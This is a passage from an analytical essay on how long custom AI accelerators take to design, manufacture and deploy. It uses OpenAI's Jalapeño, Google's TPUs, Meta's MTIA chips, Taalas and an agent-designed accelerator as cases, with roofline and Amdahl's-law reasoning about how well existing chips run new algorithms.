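All these figures could be off by a month or two. If working silicon arrived in March 2026, the figures in the second column would fall by two months. Counting from the small team of mid-2023 would add a year to the top row, but that team may not have been working on Jalapeño. OpenAI calls Jalapeño a blank-slate design, so the table has no row for a design based on an earlier one. The second-generation chip could build on Jalapeño. Tan said in September that the second-generation chip was approaching tape-out, but the companies have not published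 when work on it began.

### How much later volume comes

The last column of the table is based on a forecast by Shan and colleagues, who expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year. In June, Broadcom's Tan described a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

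Shan and colleagues describe a two-rack Jalapeño system that holds 128 chips and needs about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip including its share of the other equipment. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts would supply roughly a million chips, or somewhat fewer if that figure includes cooling for the building. The 300-megawatt site would hold about 240,000. OpenAI's next goal after its first systems is 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 chips.

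The first deployment will therefore involve a very small part of the planned total. Any systems that OpenAI deploys in 2026 may well contain the first version of the chip, A0, which the analysts tested. TSMC was already making a revised version, B0, which does about 25 percent more work per watt. But B0 wafers that entered the factory in August would come back as packaged chips between December and February and would then need testing.

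The volume date could also slip. Chips that leave the factory in the last weeks of 2027 can hardly be running in a data centre before 2028. In CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), Tan says Broadcom could ship significantly more chips but worries about whether customers would deploy them on time. He mentions memory shortages and late data-centre construction as causes of delay. Meeting the 2027 commitment in full would probably require more output earlier in the year than Shan and colleagues expect.

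### Other recorded cases

The shortest well-known lead time that includes deployment in a data centre is for Google's first TPU. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) reports that designing, building and deploying the chip took 15 months. Google has used the chip since 2015, so the figure is old, and the TPU was much simpler than a current accelerator. It used 8-bit integers and worked as a single chip, whereas OpenAI can connect up to 2,048 Jalapeño chips in one high-speed network, which its engineers had to develop along with the chip.

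The 15 months also exclude the time before Google decided to build a chip. According to Dean, the company's researchers were getting much better speech recognition from neural networks by mid-2012. At least two and a half years therefore passed between the improved algorithm and the first TPU in a data centre. This longer delay is more relevant than the 15 months to a developer with a new algorithm, but chip companies have little reason to publish it.

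Dean's 2019 estimate of 18 to 24 months also runs until the chips are working in a data centre. Tom's Hardware gives a similar range, one and a half to two years, as typical in 2026, but only for designing an ASIC from scratch, not for manufacturing it. With two factory runs of four to six months each, a project of that length would take 26 to 36 months to produce its first volume chips, 8 to 12 months longer than Dean's estimate.

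Meta counts from an earlier point. It says its engineers design a chip around projected workloads and the hardware reaches production "often two years later". This count therefore includes architecture, and "production" here probably means live use. A working chip may still wait to be deployed. In March 2026, Meta had finished testing the MTIA 400 in its laboratories but had not yet deployed it in its data centres.

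Which company looks faster can depend on whether the months after tape-out are counted. Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño's schedule "shockingly quick" beside that of Nvidia's Rubin GPU, because Jalapeño gave better test results although its tape-out came a month later. But Nvidia was starting to ship Rubin systems to customers in August 2026, ten months after tape-out. If Jalapeño is first deployed in December, that will be 13 months after its tape-out. Nvidia still reached customers first, though the real gap in lead times would be less than three months because systems ship before they are deployed.

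Broadcom's claim about speed has the opposite fault. Tan says the company has consistently been the fastest to take TPUs "from product definition to production", without respins, but he doesn't say how many months that takes. As evidence, he says Broadcom is shipping Google's TPU 8i before the TPU 8t, even though MediaTek, a rival design company, started work on the 8t earlier. This is fair evidence that two chips of the same generation can have quite different lead times, but the comparison comes from one of the competitors, and the 8t is a training chip, which may be harder to develop.

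| Chip or estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU (history, in use since 2015) | Start of design | Use in data centres | 15 months |
| Typical project, Dean (history, 2019) | Start of the project | Installation in a production data centre | 18 to 24 months |
| Typical new ASIC, Tom's Hardware (2026) | Start of design | End of design | 18 to 24 months |
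| Meta's accelerators (2026) | Workload forecast | Production, probably live use | Often two years |
| Nvidia's Rubin GPU (2026) | Tape-out | First shipments to customers | About 10 months |
| Jalapeño, as OpenAI counts | "Initial design" | Tape-out | 9 months |
| Jalapeño, as Shan and colleagues count | First hiring | Tape-out | About 16 months |
| Jalapeño, to planned first deployment | "Initial design" | December 2026 | About 22 months |
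| Jalapeño, to forecast volume | "Initial design" | Late 2027 | About 34 months |

These cases over-represent quick and completed projects, because companies like to publicise quick ones and cancelled programmes never produce a lead time. Shan and colleagues remark that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI without establishing successful programmes. This understates the progress of Meta, which already uses its own chips on a large scale to rank and recommend content. But it suggests that the typical attempt takes longer than the ones in the table.

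### When "one to two years" is right

For a company that already has a chip team and an experienced design partner, one to two years is a reasonable estimate of the time from the start of design to first deployment. Google's first TPU took 15 months, Dean's range ends at 24, and Jalapeño will have taken about 22 if OpenAI meets its plan. The estimate is too low for a newcomer that has yet to hire its engineers. With hiring included, even Jalapeño, which both OpenAI and SemiAnalysis regard as exceptionally fast, would take about 29 months.

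The "one to two years" figure does not include the time to volume deployment. For Jalapeño, that comes about a year after the first systems, nearly three years after initial design and almost three and a half years after the first hiring. First working silicon is enough for a developer that wants to test an algorithm on its own chip, but serving hundreds of millions of users requires volume deployment.

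The first premise of the lead-time argument therefore holds, and it understates the delay for large-scale use. If a government had banned new custom chips in February 2025, when OpenAI's nine months probably began, OpenAI would have lost no working data-centre capacity before December 2026, and most of the loss would have come in late 2027 or later.

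## How far the cycle can be shortened

If OpenAI meets its plan, Jalapeño will take 22 months from initial design to first deployment, about nine before tape-out and 13 after it. Most ways of shortening a chip's development save time only before tape-out or only after it. Reused designs and AI tools mainly save design time, while an older manufacturing process saves factory time. An FPGA avoids the factory run, but it is much slower than a purpose-made chip.

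### Reusing chiplets

Many accelerators combine several dies, called chiplets, in one package. Meta's MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet, two network chiplets and several stacks of HBM. The MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets, and the MTIA 500 will have four smaller ones. Meta says improvements take months instead of years because engineers can upgrade each chiplet separately.

Most of this saving comes before tape-out. If a team redesigns the compute chiplet and keeps the network chiplet, it doesn't have to describe, verify or lay out the network chiplet again, and its masks already exist. The team still has to check that the old and new dies work together, and the foundry takes as long as before to process wafers for the new die and package it with the others.

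Chiplets also let a company use a different manufacturing process for each die. Using the same racks and networks for several chip designs, as Meta did for its last three, shortens server integration late in the project.

### Release cadence and lead time

Meta can plan a new chip about every six months, despite lead times of around two years, because it develops several generations at once.

The timetable below shows how this works for an imaginary company. Each chip takes 24 months: six for the forecast and architecture, six for detailed design, and twelve for manufacture, testing and the first volume run. The company starts a new chip every six months.

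| Chip | Work starts | Specification frozen | Tape-out | In data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| B | July 2026 | January 2027 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| C | January 2027 | July 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| D | July 2027 | January 2028 | July 2028 | July 2029 |

From January 2028, the company has a new chip every six months, although each one takes two years. It has to pay for four projects at a time.

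A new algorithm can influence a chip's architecture only until the specification is frozen. If researchers publish one at the start of June 2026, the architects can just fit it into chip A, which reaches data centres 19 months later. An algorithm published at the start of August misses chip A and has to wait for chip B, which arrives after 23 months. In general:

delay = wait for the next freeze + time from freeze to deployment

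The second term is 18 months in this example. The wait for the next freeze ranges from zero to one release interval, so it averages half an interval. The average delay is therefore 21 months with a new chip every six months, 24 months with one a year, and 30 months with one every two years. A faster cadence shortens the average delay but can't bring it below 18 months.

Architects can make some changes later. A new number format might affect only part of one chiplet, so they could leave that part open until closer to tape-out. They can also make changes in a corrected version of the chip. For example, Shan and colleagues found that OpenAI had much improved the tracing on Jalapeño's second version, B0, probably after running programs on the first. Tracing records what the chip does as a program runs. An algorithm that needs a very different balance of memory and multipliers would still have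 to wait for a new generation.

Overlapping generations also slow learning from experience. When chip A goes into use in January 2028, the specifications of B, C and D are already frozen. The fifth chip, due in January 2030, is the first that can benefit from experience with A in a data centre. OpenAI faces a similar problem. In August 2026, before it had deployed any Jalapeño systems, OpenAI described the second generation as "deep in development" and the third as taking shape.

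Meta's six-month cadence was still mostly a plan in March 2026. Only one of the four new chips, the MTIA 300, was in production. Meta scheduled mass deployment of the MTIA 450 for early 2027 and of the MTIA 500 for sometime in 2027.

### Changing only a few layers

A foundry can save factory time by making most of a chip before it knows exactly what the chip is for. In a structured ASIC, the transistors and most of the wiring are standard, and the customer's design affects only a few layers. Sandia National Laboratories' *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services* describes a version that designers configure through the vias, the vertical connections between layers of wiring. Its base has already passed qualification tests, which reduces both risk and time.

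Taalas applies a similar idea to the weights of a language model. To put a different model on its HC1 chip, the company changes two layers of metal, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Futurum Group's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* puts the total number of layers at roughly 100. Taalas claims a turnaround of two months from receiving the weights to having working cards.

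The two-month figure is plausible only if TSMC starts from partly finished wafers. Even at the best ordinary factory pace of 0.8 days per layer, 100 layers would take 80 days. But if the custom layers come near the end and, for example, only 20 layers remain, the factory would need 16 to 30 days. That would leave at least a month to make the masks, package and test the chips, and assemble the cards. Taalas would have to order the unfinished wafers months earlier, before it knew which model they would carry.

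Developing the platform took far longer. Taalas launched its first product in February 2026, two and a half years after its founding. It had announced only one model in silicon by then, so outsiders could not check the turnaround time on a second one. Bajic expected a second model in the company's laboratories that spring.

The platform can also go out of date. When Taalas began designing it, the industry had no standard format for very low-precision numbers, so the company chose its own 3-bit format. The finished chip mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights and gives somewhat worse answers than the same model on a GPU. To fix this, Taalas is moving to a standard 4-bit format, which requires a second-generation platform. A new algorithm could also require a new platform if it needed arithmetic that the fixed layers can't do. Taalas keeps its design details secret, so it is hard to know how different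 a model can be before it needs a new platform.

A large model also needs many versions of the chip. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters, and The Next Platform reports that the next generation will hold up to 20 billion. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need 34 of those next-generation chips. Each would hold a different part of the model and need its own two masks, for a total of 68 masks. That is close to the 81 needed for a complete 5-nanometre design, although mask shops could make many of the 68 at the same time.

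AMD evidently considers the technology worth having. It completed its purchase of Taalas on November 17, 2026, for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, as 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

### Older processes and FPGAs

TSMC makes the HC1 on its older 6-nanometre process. Older processes usually have fewer layers, so wafers spend less time in the factory. Wang cites a 2021 industry estimate of about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for an advanced one, a difference of two to eight weeks per factory run. In 2026, the shorter queue may save even more time, because the HC1 needs no 3-nanometre wafers, HBM or advanced packaging, all of which are scarce.

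The disadvantage of an older process is that its transistors are larger and use more energy. Taalas can tolerate this because its design is so specialised. A more flexible accelerator on the same process would be less able to compete with current GPUs.

An FPGA removes even more of the delay. Engineers still have to design and verify the circuit, but they can fix a mistake far more easily by loading a corrected version.

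A circuit takes up more space and runs more slowly on an FPGA than on a custom chip. The AI system in *Design Conductor 2.0* designed the same encryption circuit for an FPGA and for a model of a 7-nanometre process. The clock rate was 1 gigahertz on the FPGA and 3.2 gigahertz in the 7-nanometre layout. The system also had to restructure the circuit, because a design that works well in one technology may work poorly in the other. FPGAs are therefore good for testing a new circuit or using it on a small scale, but they are a poor replacement for a large stock of accelerators.

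### An accelerator designed by AI agents

Verkor's *Design Conductor 2.0* describes a recent example of fast design. On March 24, 2026, Google announced TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces the memory language models need by storing the numbers in their KV cache with fewer bits. The KV cache holds a model's intermediate results for all the earlier tokens as it generates text. It grows with the length of the text and can take up much of an accelerator's memory.

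On May 7, 44 days later, Verkor published a design for VerTQ, an accelerator with TurboQuant built into its circuits. Verkor's AI agents had produced the design in about 80 hours. VerTQ sits between a processor and its memory. It compresses the cache by a factor of 4.3 and computes attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to earlier ones, without first decompressing the data.

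The 44 days began after Google's researchers had described the algorithm, TurboQuant, in a 2025 paper. Verkor gave its agents that paper, an existing software version of the algorithm and about a page of instructions. People also chose the FPGA, the clock rate and the number of bits, and told the agents to leave out all error handling.

The agents then worked out the architecture, wrote the circuit description and test programs, and used design software to fit the circuit onto a large Xilinx FPGA at 125 megahertz. They tested each block against a reference program in Python. They also simulated the whole design with data from all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, but with a context of only 64 tokens because Verkor had few simulation servers. The paper suggests that an emulator or a server farm would allow tests with 32,000 tokens.

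In these tests, the agents found that a circuit for calculating exponentials was sometimes too inaccurate, so they replaced its formula. The design's results still differ slightly from the reference program's. The agents traced each difference and found that most came from reasonable trade-offs between accuracy and efficiency.

Nobody manufactured a chip, and the system tests ran in simulation. Verkor estimates that the version with eight attention units would occupy about 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process. The HC1 covers 815 square millimetres, about 140 times as much. VerTQ is only one part of an accelerator. A data-centre chip would also need connections to HBM, a network to other chips and many more multipliers for the rest of the model. NYU Tandon's *From “Chip Chat” to “Chip In Hand”* reports an earlier project in which researchers designed a chip through conversations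 with a language model and had it manufactured.

Even so, VerTQ is good evidence that AI can greatly shorten the early design work. Verkor's previous system, from December 2025, took 12 hours to design a simple processor and needed a very precise specification, while the new one wrote its own from a general idea. Verification and timing (making signals arrive within one clock tick) used the most computing, much as they take most of a human team's effort. Verkor found that human review had become the main bottleneck.

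### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

Jalapeño is a better test of what AI can do for a large chip, because TSMC has manufactured it. OpenAI says that AI helped the team explore possible implementations and shortened the loops in which engineers design, measure and verify a circuit. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI assistance also reduced the area of the matrix engine by 10 percent and that of the circuits for other parallel arithmetic by 8 percent. The smaller circuits let OpenAI fit more computing power into the chip, but these figures don't show how much time AI saved.

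AI also helped after tape-out. Each new family of models needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out the main calculations on a chip. Using OpenAI's Codex coding tool, the team got three open-weight models running fast on Jalapeño within two months, although none had been in the original production plan. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Faster programming shortens bring-up and makes it easier to run new algorithms on an existing chip.

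It is unknown how many months AI saved before tape-out. In its June announcement, OpenAI credited the fast schedule to close work between its software and hardware teams, Broadcom's experience, and the use of its models for "parts of" the design and optimisation, but it did not estimate the effect of each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the degree to which the models had shortened the timeline "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. Broadcom's reuse of its own circuits could also account for a good part of the saving.

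Shibo Chen, an architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, predicts in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (2026) that many chip projects will take only six to nine months. He says that design problems that used to take weeks to fix now often take days. He gives no data for the forecast and does not say whether the six to nine months include manufacturing, but he expects faster design to expose production limits sooner.

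### A formula for the whole cycle

Wang's *Between Spark and Silicon* has a simple formula for the effect of faster stages on a whole project:

new time ÷ old time = h + w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + w₅/s₅

Here w is the share of the old total time that a stage took, and s is how many times faster the stage becomes. The overhead, h, is the extra time people spend managing and checking the new way of working, as a share of the old total time.

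The next table applies Wang's central scenario for an ASIC to a 24-month project. The last column shows what would happen if specification, circuit description, verification and layout took no time and the other stages stayed the same.

| Stage | Share of old time | Old time (months) | Speed-up | New time (months) | With instant design (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and circuit description | 15% | 3.6 | 4 | 0.9 | 0 |
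| Verification and debugging | 35% | 8.4 | 2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Integration and layout | 20% | 4.8 | 1.25 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Manufacture and production testing | 20% | 4.8 | 1.03 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Bring-up and qualification | 10% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overhead | – | 0 | – | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **24** | – | **16.3** | **7.9** |

The new cycle takes 0.68 times as long as the old one in the central scenario and 0.33 times as long with instant design. Wang also gives a conservative scenario, in which the 24 months fall to about 21, and an optimistic one, in which they fall to 12.

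The formula shows why a large speed-up in one task can have a modest effect on the total. Wang mentions Synopsys's claim that its AI tools can produce a verified circuit description up to 50 times faster. If that speed-up applied to all of the first two stages, which take half of the old time, and nothing else changed, the project would still take about 13 months.

Wang calls all the shares and speed-ups hypothetical and did not fit them to any projects. The formula also treats each stage as starting when the previous one ends. In real projects the stages overlap, so a faster stage saves no time if the team is waiting for something else. For example, if verification is already holding up the project, finishing the circuit description earlier may not help.

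To replace the assumptions, researchers would need dated records of each stage from many projects, including overlaps between stages and time spent waiting for tools, approvals and factory capacity. They would have to compare projects of similar difficulty with and without the new tools, and hold both groups to the same testing standard. Wang also asks for records of human effort, computing costs, faults that escaped the tests, and respins. Researchers would need records of failed projects too, because averaging only the successful ones would make development look faster than it is.

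The times in the table exclude respins. Wang's second formula adds the probability of each kind of respin multiplied by the delay it causes. If better verification halved the 95 percent respin rate in the 2026 Siemens survey, the average project would save about two and a half to four months. That is nearly as much as the table's saving from making verification twice as fast.

### The time that manufacturing still takes

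The eight-month estimate for instant design is probably too short for a data-centre accelerator. Wang's ASIC scenario ends with a qualified chip and allows 4.8 months for manufacture, which is enough for only one factory run. A normal project needs a second run for volume production, which adds four to six months. The total is then 12 to 14 months, even if the design takes no time and the first version works.

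Jalapeño's dates point to a similar limit. Even if OpenAI had designed the chip instantly, it would still have needed the 13 months between tape-out and planned first deployment. Those months make up 59 percent of the 22-month project, compared with 30 percent for the stages after tape-out in Wang's scenario. Halving the nine months of design would shorten the whole project by only about a fifth.

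AI can speed up some manufacturing-related work. Wang cites a report by Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys that certain mask calculations had become 40 to 60 times faster, but this does not shorten wafer processing itself. Wang also cites a 2026 industry analysis that associates AI in factories with only about 3 to 5 percent more equipment output in selected uses, and more output does not necessarily mean that each wafer finishes sooner.

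Changing how the factory works could save more time. If Rapidus delivers ordinary wafers in 50 days instead of the typical 120, each factory run would be about ten weeks shorter. Two runs would save four to five months, reducing the 12 to 14 months to roughly seven to ten. Until a foundry achieves this in mass production, a developer that wants a new large accelerator in quantity should expect to wait at least a year, however good its design tools are.

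## How well existing chips run a new algorithm

A new accelerator takes a year or more to arrive in quantity, so a developer with a new algorithm has to start on existing chips, which were not designed for it. The third premise of the lead-time argument is that these chips run most new algorithms well enough. How well they run a particular algorithm depends on which part of the computation has changed.

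### Three grades of change

A new algorithm can require a software change, be a poor fit for the chip, or need a missing operation.

In a software change, the chip already has all the operations the algorithm needs, in roughly the right proportions, so programmers only have to write new kernels. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses an attention method called multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the KV cache. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had no MLA kernels of its own until it benchmarked DeepSeek's R1 model on finished Jalapeño chips. OpenAI's Codex tool then wrote the kernels without help from its kernel engineers, and the system produced more than 700 tokens per second for a single user. DeepSeek had published MLA in 2024, before OpenAI completed the chip's design, so this example does not fully test how the chip runs an unforeseeable algorithm.

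An algorithm that suits a chip poorly still gives the right answers but leaves much of the chip idle. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design. These networks route results between groups of artificial neurons according to how well the groups agree, a step that does not reduce neatly to large matrix multiplications. Capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs, but their performance drops sharply on GPUs and TPUs. Hooker's other example is unstructured pruning, in which developers delete individual weights that contribute little to a model's answers. The remaining weights are scattered across the matrix. A chip that multiplies whole blocks of numbers still processes the gaps, so deleting 90 percent of the weights may save hardly any time.

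An operation is missing when the chip has no circuit for it. Google's first TPU did matrix arithmetic only on 8-bit integers, which Dean explains was enough for inference with many important models. Training makes very small corrections to the weights, so it needs a much wider range of values, and Google had to build a new chip to support it. That chip, the TPU v2, used the bfloat16 format and went into use in 2017, about two years after the first TPU.

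Programmers can often work around an operation that a programmable chip lacks, but the algorithm runs more slowly than it would with hardware support. For example, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, as the first TPU with built-in arithmetic for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). On an older TPU, a programmer can store numbers in 8 bits and convert them to 16 bits before multiplying, which saves memory but doesn't speed up the multiplication. Figures from Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, are consistent with this. They list the same peak speed for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on the TPU v5p, but on Ironwood they list 8-bit arithmetic as twice as fast as 16-bit.

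### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate how poor a fit is. A chip can't work faster than its multipliers allow, and it can't process data faster than the memory delivers it. The lower of the two limits applies:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" means the number of calculations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The model is named after the shape of its graph, which slopes upwards while memory is the limit and flattens once arithmetic is the limit.

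Shan and colleagues put the peak speed of Jalapeño's revised version at 13.4 petaFLOPS (13.4 million billion operations per second) in a 4-bit format. Its memory bandwidth is 15.4 terabytes per second, so a program needs to do about 870 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to reach peak speed. The table shows what happens to a program that starts with 100 operations per byte.

| Program | Operations per byte | Limit set by memory (petaFLOPS) | Attainable speed (petaFLOPS) | Share of peak |
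|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 11% |
| With a quarter of the memory traffic | 400 | 6.16 | 6.16 | 46% |
| With a tenth of the memory traffic | 1,000 | 15.4 | 13.4 | 100% |

Cutting memory traffic to a quarter makes the program four times as fast on the same chip. Programmers can sometimes reduce traffic by combining several steps, so that intermediate results stay in the chip's fast memory. Changing the algorithm can also reduce traffic, as TurboQuant is meant to do by shrinking the KV cache. Once traffic has fallen by a factor of about 8.7, arithmetic limits the program's speed, and further cuts don't make it faster.

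Language models do few operations per byte fetched when they generate text. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes four operations per byte. If the chip serves 25 users at once, it can use each weight 25 times per fetch, which makes 100 operations per byte. It would need about 220 users to reach peak speed, and more in practice because it also has to fetch each user's separate KV cache.

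The share of peak speed an algorithm reaches is a poor guide to whether it is worth using. Suppose a new algorithm reaches only 11 percent of a chip's peak where an old one reaches 46 percent, but needs one-twentieth as many operations. It performs operations at about a quarter of the rate and still finishes in about a fifth of the time. Chips' arithmetic speed has also grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Based on figures in the 2026 paper by Jouppi and colleagues, the TPU v2 needed about 66 operations per byte to reach its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, while Ironwood needs about 316. A program with 100 operations per byte could reach the TPU v2's full peak but only 32 percent of Ironwood's, yet it would run about 16 times as fast on Ironwood.

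Developers can use the same model to fit an algorithm to a chip before they train anything. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) searches 1,942 designs for small language models. The best design depended on which hardware limit applied. That limit affected how much of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, should be active at once.

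The roofline is an upper bound, and real programs fall below it. They lose time when kernels start, when parts of the chip wait for one another, and when chips exchange data. According to Shan and colleagues, these fixed delays particularly hurt GPU performance when there are few users, and OpenAI designed Jalapeño to reduce them.

### The limit on what a purpose-built chip can gain

A purpose-built chip can help with a poor fit, but only with the part of the work that it speeds up. If that part takes a fraction x of the running time and the new chip does it s times as fast, then:

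total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − x) + x/s)

If a chip speeds up only the part of an algorithm that takes a fraction x of the running time, the whole algorithm can't run more than 1/(1 − x) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* applies it to the Kalman filter, a method for estimating something like an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. A special chip could invert the matrices while a GPU does the multiplications. Suppose the inversions take 80 percent of the time. A chip that does them 10 times as fast makes the whole filter 3.6 times as fast, and one that does them 100 times as fast raises this only to 4.8, close to the limit of 5. If the inversions took 30 percent of the time, even an infinitely fast chip would make the filter only 1.4 times as fast.

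This calculation assumes that the GPU does the rest of the work at its old speed and that moving data between the two chips takes no time. A chip that also speeds up the remaining steps can exceed the limit, while slow transfers between chips reduce the gain.

Recommendation models, which choose advertisements or videos, use embeddings, tables that convert each word or product into a list of numbers. A single table can take up 100 gigabytes. Looking up scattered rows involves little arithmetic, so a large matrix multiplier helps little, and Google added small processors called SparseCores to its TPUs to do this work. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that SparseCores make models that rely on embeddings five to seven times as fast and take up only 5 percent of the chip's area and power. By Amdahl's law, if the rest of the model ran no faster, a fivefold gain means that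 embeddings had been taking at least 80 percent of the time.

The roofline model shows what kind of new chip would help. A version of Jalapeño with twice as many multipliers would be no faster for a program with 100 operations per byte. To speed up the program, the designer would have to add memory bandwidth or keep more of the data beside the multipliers. Whether the gain would repay the cost of a chip also depends on how much the developer would use it.

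### What Google's and Meta's chips have had to run

The best public record of changing workloads comes from Google, which does more than 90 percent of its training on TPUs. Jouppi and colleagues (2023) give the share of TPUs running each type of network at four dates.

| Type of network | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (training and inference) | February 2020 (inference) | October 2022 (training) |
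|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered networks and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent networks | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | – | 21% | 28% | 57% |

Convolutional networks mainly process images. Recurrent networks read text one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words in a passage at once and so makes much better use of parallel hardware. Transformers made up a fifth of the workload less than two years after Google researchers introduced them in 2017. By 2026, according to the later paper, they made up 74 percent of training. Recurrent networks had fallen below 0.5 percent, and diffusion models, which create images and other data by gradually removing noise, had overtaken convolutional networks.

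Recurrent networks' share probably fell less suddenly than the drop from 29 to 2 percent suggests. The 2020 figure covers inference and the 2022 figure covers training, and a company can keep using an old model for years after its researchers stop training similar ones. The table still strongly supports the lead-time argument's second premise, that algorithms often change within the one to two years a chip takes to arrive.

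It also provides good evidence for the third premise, because Google didn't need a new kind of chip for transformers. A diagram of the TPU v2, which Google deployed in 2017, still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood, although later versions have more and larger components. Google began designing the TPU v4 two years before the 2020 paper on GPT-3 started the boom in large language models. The finished chips trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, over 50 days at 57.8 percent of their peak arithmetic speed, compared with 11 percent at the start of the roofline example above.

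Smaller changes are far more frequent. One of Google's recommendation models went through 43 versions between 2017 and 2022, about one every six weeks. Its weights grew 4.2-fold and its embeddings 3.8-fold, and it ran on all five TPU products of the period. Google needed only new software for changes like these.

Google's engineers wrote both papers, so they were judging their own design, and they acknowledge that not every accelerator has lasted as well. Google's researchers also had plenty of TPUs and good reason to invent models that suited the chips. The close fit between TPUs and transformers may therefore owe as much to the choice of models as to the chips' flexibility.

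Meta's workload has shifted in a similar way. Meta optimised the MTIA 300 for models that rank and recommend content, its main workload before generative AI took off. For the MTIA 400, it multiplied 8-bit arithmetic speed by five but increased memory bandwidth by only 51 percent. It then doubled the bandwidth for the MTIA 450 and plans to increase it by another 50 percent for the MTIA 500, because memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates text. The 450 also has circuits for softmax, a step in attention that had become a bottleneck.

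Meta still trains recommendation models on the MTIA 300 despite the shift, and the chip's fast communication parts became a basis for the later generations. A company with several large workloads can keep using an older chip in this way, but a start-up that designs a chip around its only algorithm has no other workload to run on it.

### How designers allow for change

Designers can't predict the next algorithm, but they can limit how much of a chip serves only the current one. Jouppi and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that special circuits for recurrent networks would have been little use once those networks declined. Google's SparseCores were a safer choice because they were small and programmable. As use shifted from recommendation models toward transformers, Google's programmers also began using the SparseCores to move data between chips and to help with text generation.

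Shan and colleagues call OpenAI's Jalapeño a general inference chip, disputing much of the press coverage, which described it as a chip for the company's own models. OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño for all current and future large language models. Its engineers have also run a fluid simulation on the chip, as well as the video game Doom at 36 frames per second.

One of OpenAI's main design choices was to use one kind of chip for both phases of inference, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model reads the user's prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so it uses each weight many times and arithmetic is usually the limit. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth is usually the limit. Because the limits differ, an operator could instead buy chips with more multipliers for prefill and chips with more memory bandwidth for decode.

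For example, suppose an operator has 50 prefill chips and 50 decode chips, all busy, with the work split evenly between the two phases. If users start sending longer prompts and prefill grows to 70 percent of the work, the prefill chips become the bottleneck. The system can then do only 71 percent as much work as before, and 29 of the decode chips stand idle while requests wait. With 100 identical chips, the operator could move 20 from decode to prefill. The specialised chips would have to be 1.4 times as fast as the general ones to match their throughput.

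Separate chips must also send the KV cache over the network between the two phases, which takes time and power. Shan and colleagues accept that separate groups of chips can still be better where demand is large and predictable. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) criticises the industry for overlooking the different needs within inference, and blames multi-year design cycles and commercial pressure to ship a single product. On this view, a single general chip gives up some efficiency that a faster design process could have captured.

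OpenAI also made Jalapeño's matrix units suitable for small matrices. TPUs and some other accelerators use very large systolic arrays, which are grids of multipliers that pass numbers along in step. One of the Ironwood TPU's main arrays has 256 × 256 multipliers. A 128 × 128 block of weights would exactly fill a TPU v2 array but only a quarter of an Ironwood array, unless the software can combine several blocks. Smaller units waste less capacity when a new model has dimensions the designers did not expect.

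This flexibility seems to have slowed Jalapeño only a little. On the models that Shan and colleagues tested, it did more work per unit of power than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in almost every setting. OpenAI supplied the figures, though the analysts watched some of the runs. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, which are easier to tune for than the long, repeated exchanges of AI agents. The tests also left out the largest recent models.

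Meta relies more on software. Its programmers can use PyTorch, the most common programming framework for neural networks, and run the same production model on GPUs and MTIA chips without rewriting it. If a new model runs poorly on MTIA chips, Meta can run it on GPUs until a better chip arrives.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had developed most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but networks with many layers were impractical to train on CPUs. Most AI research at the time concerned systems of logical rules, which suited the computers and programming languages of the period. Neural networks succeeded only after researchers began running them on GPUs in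 the 2000s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

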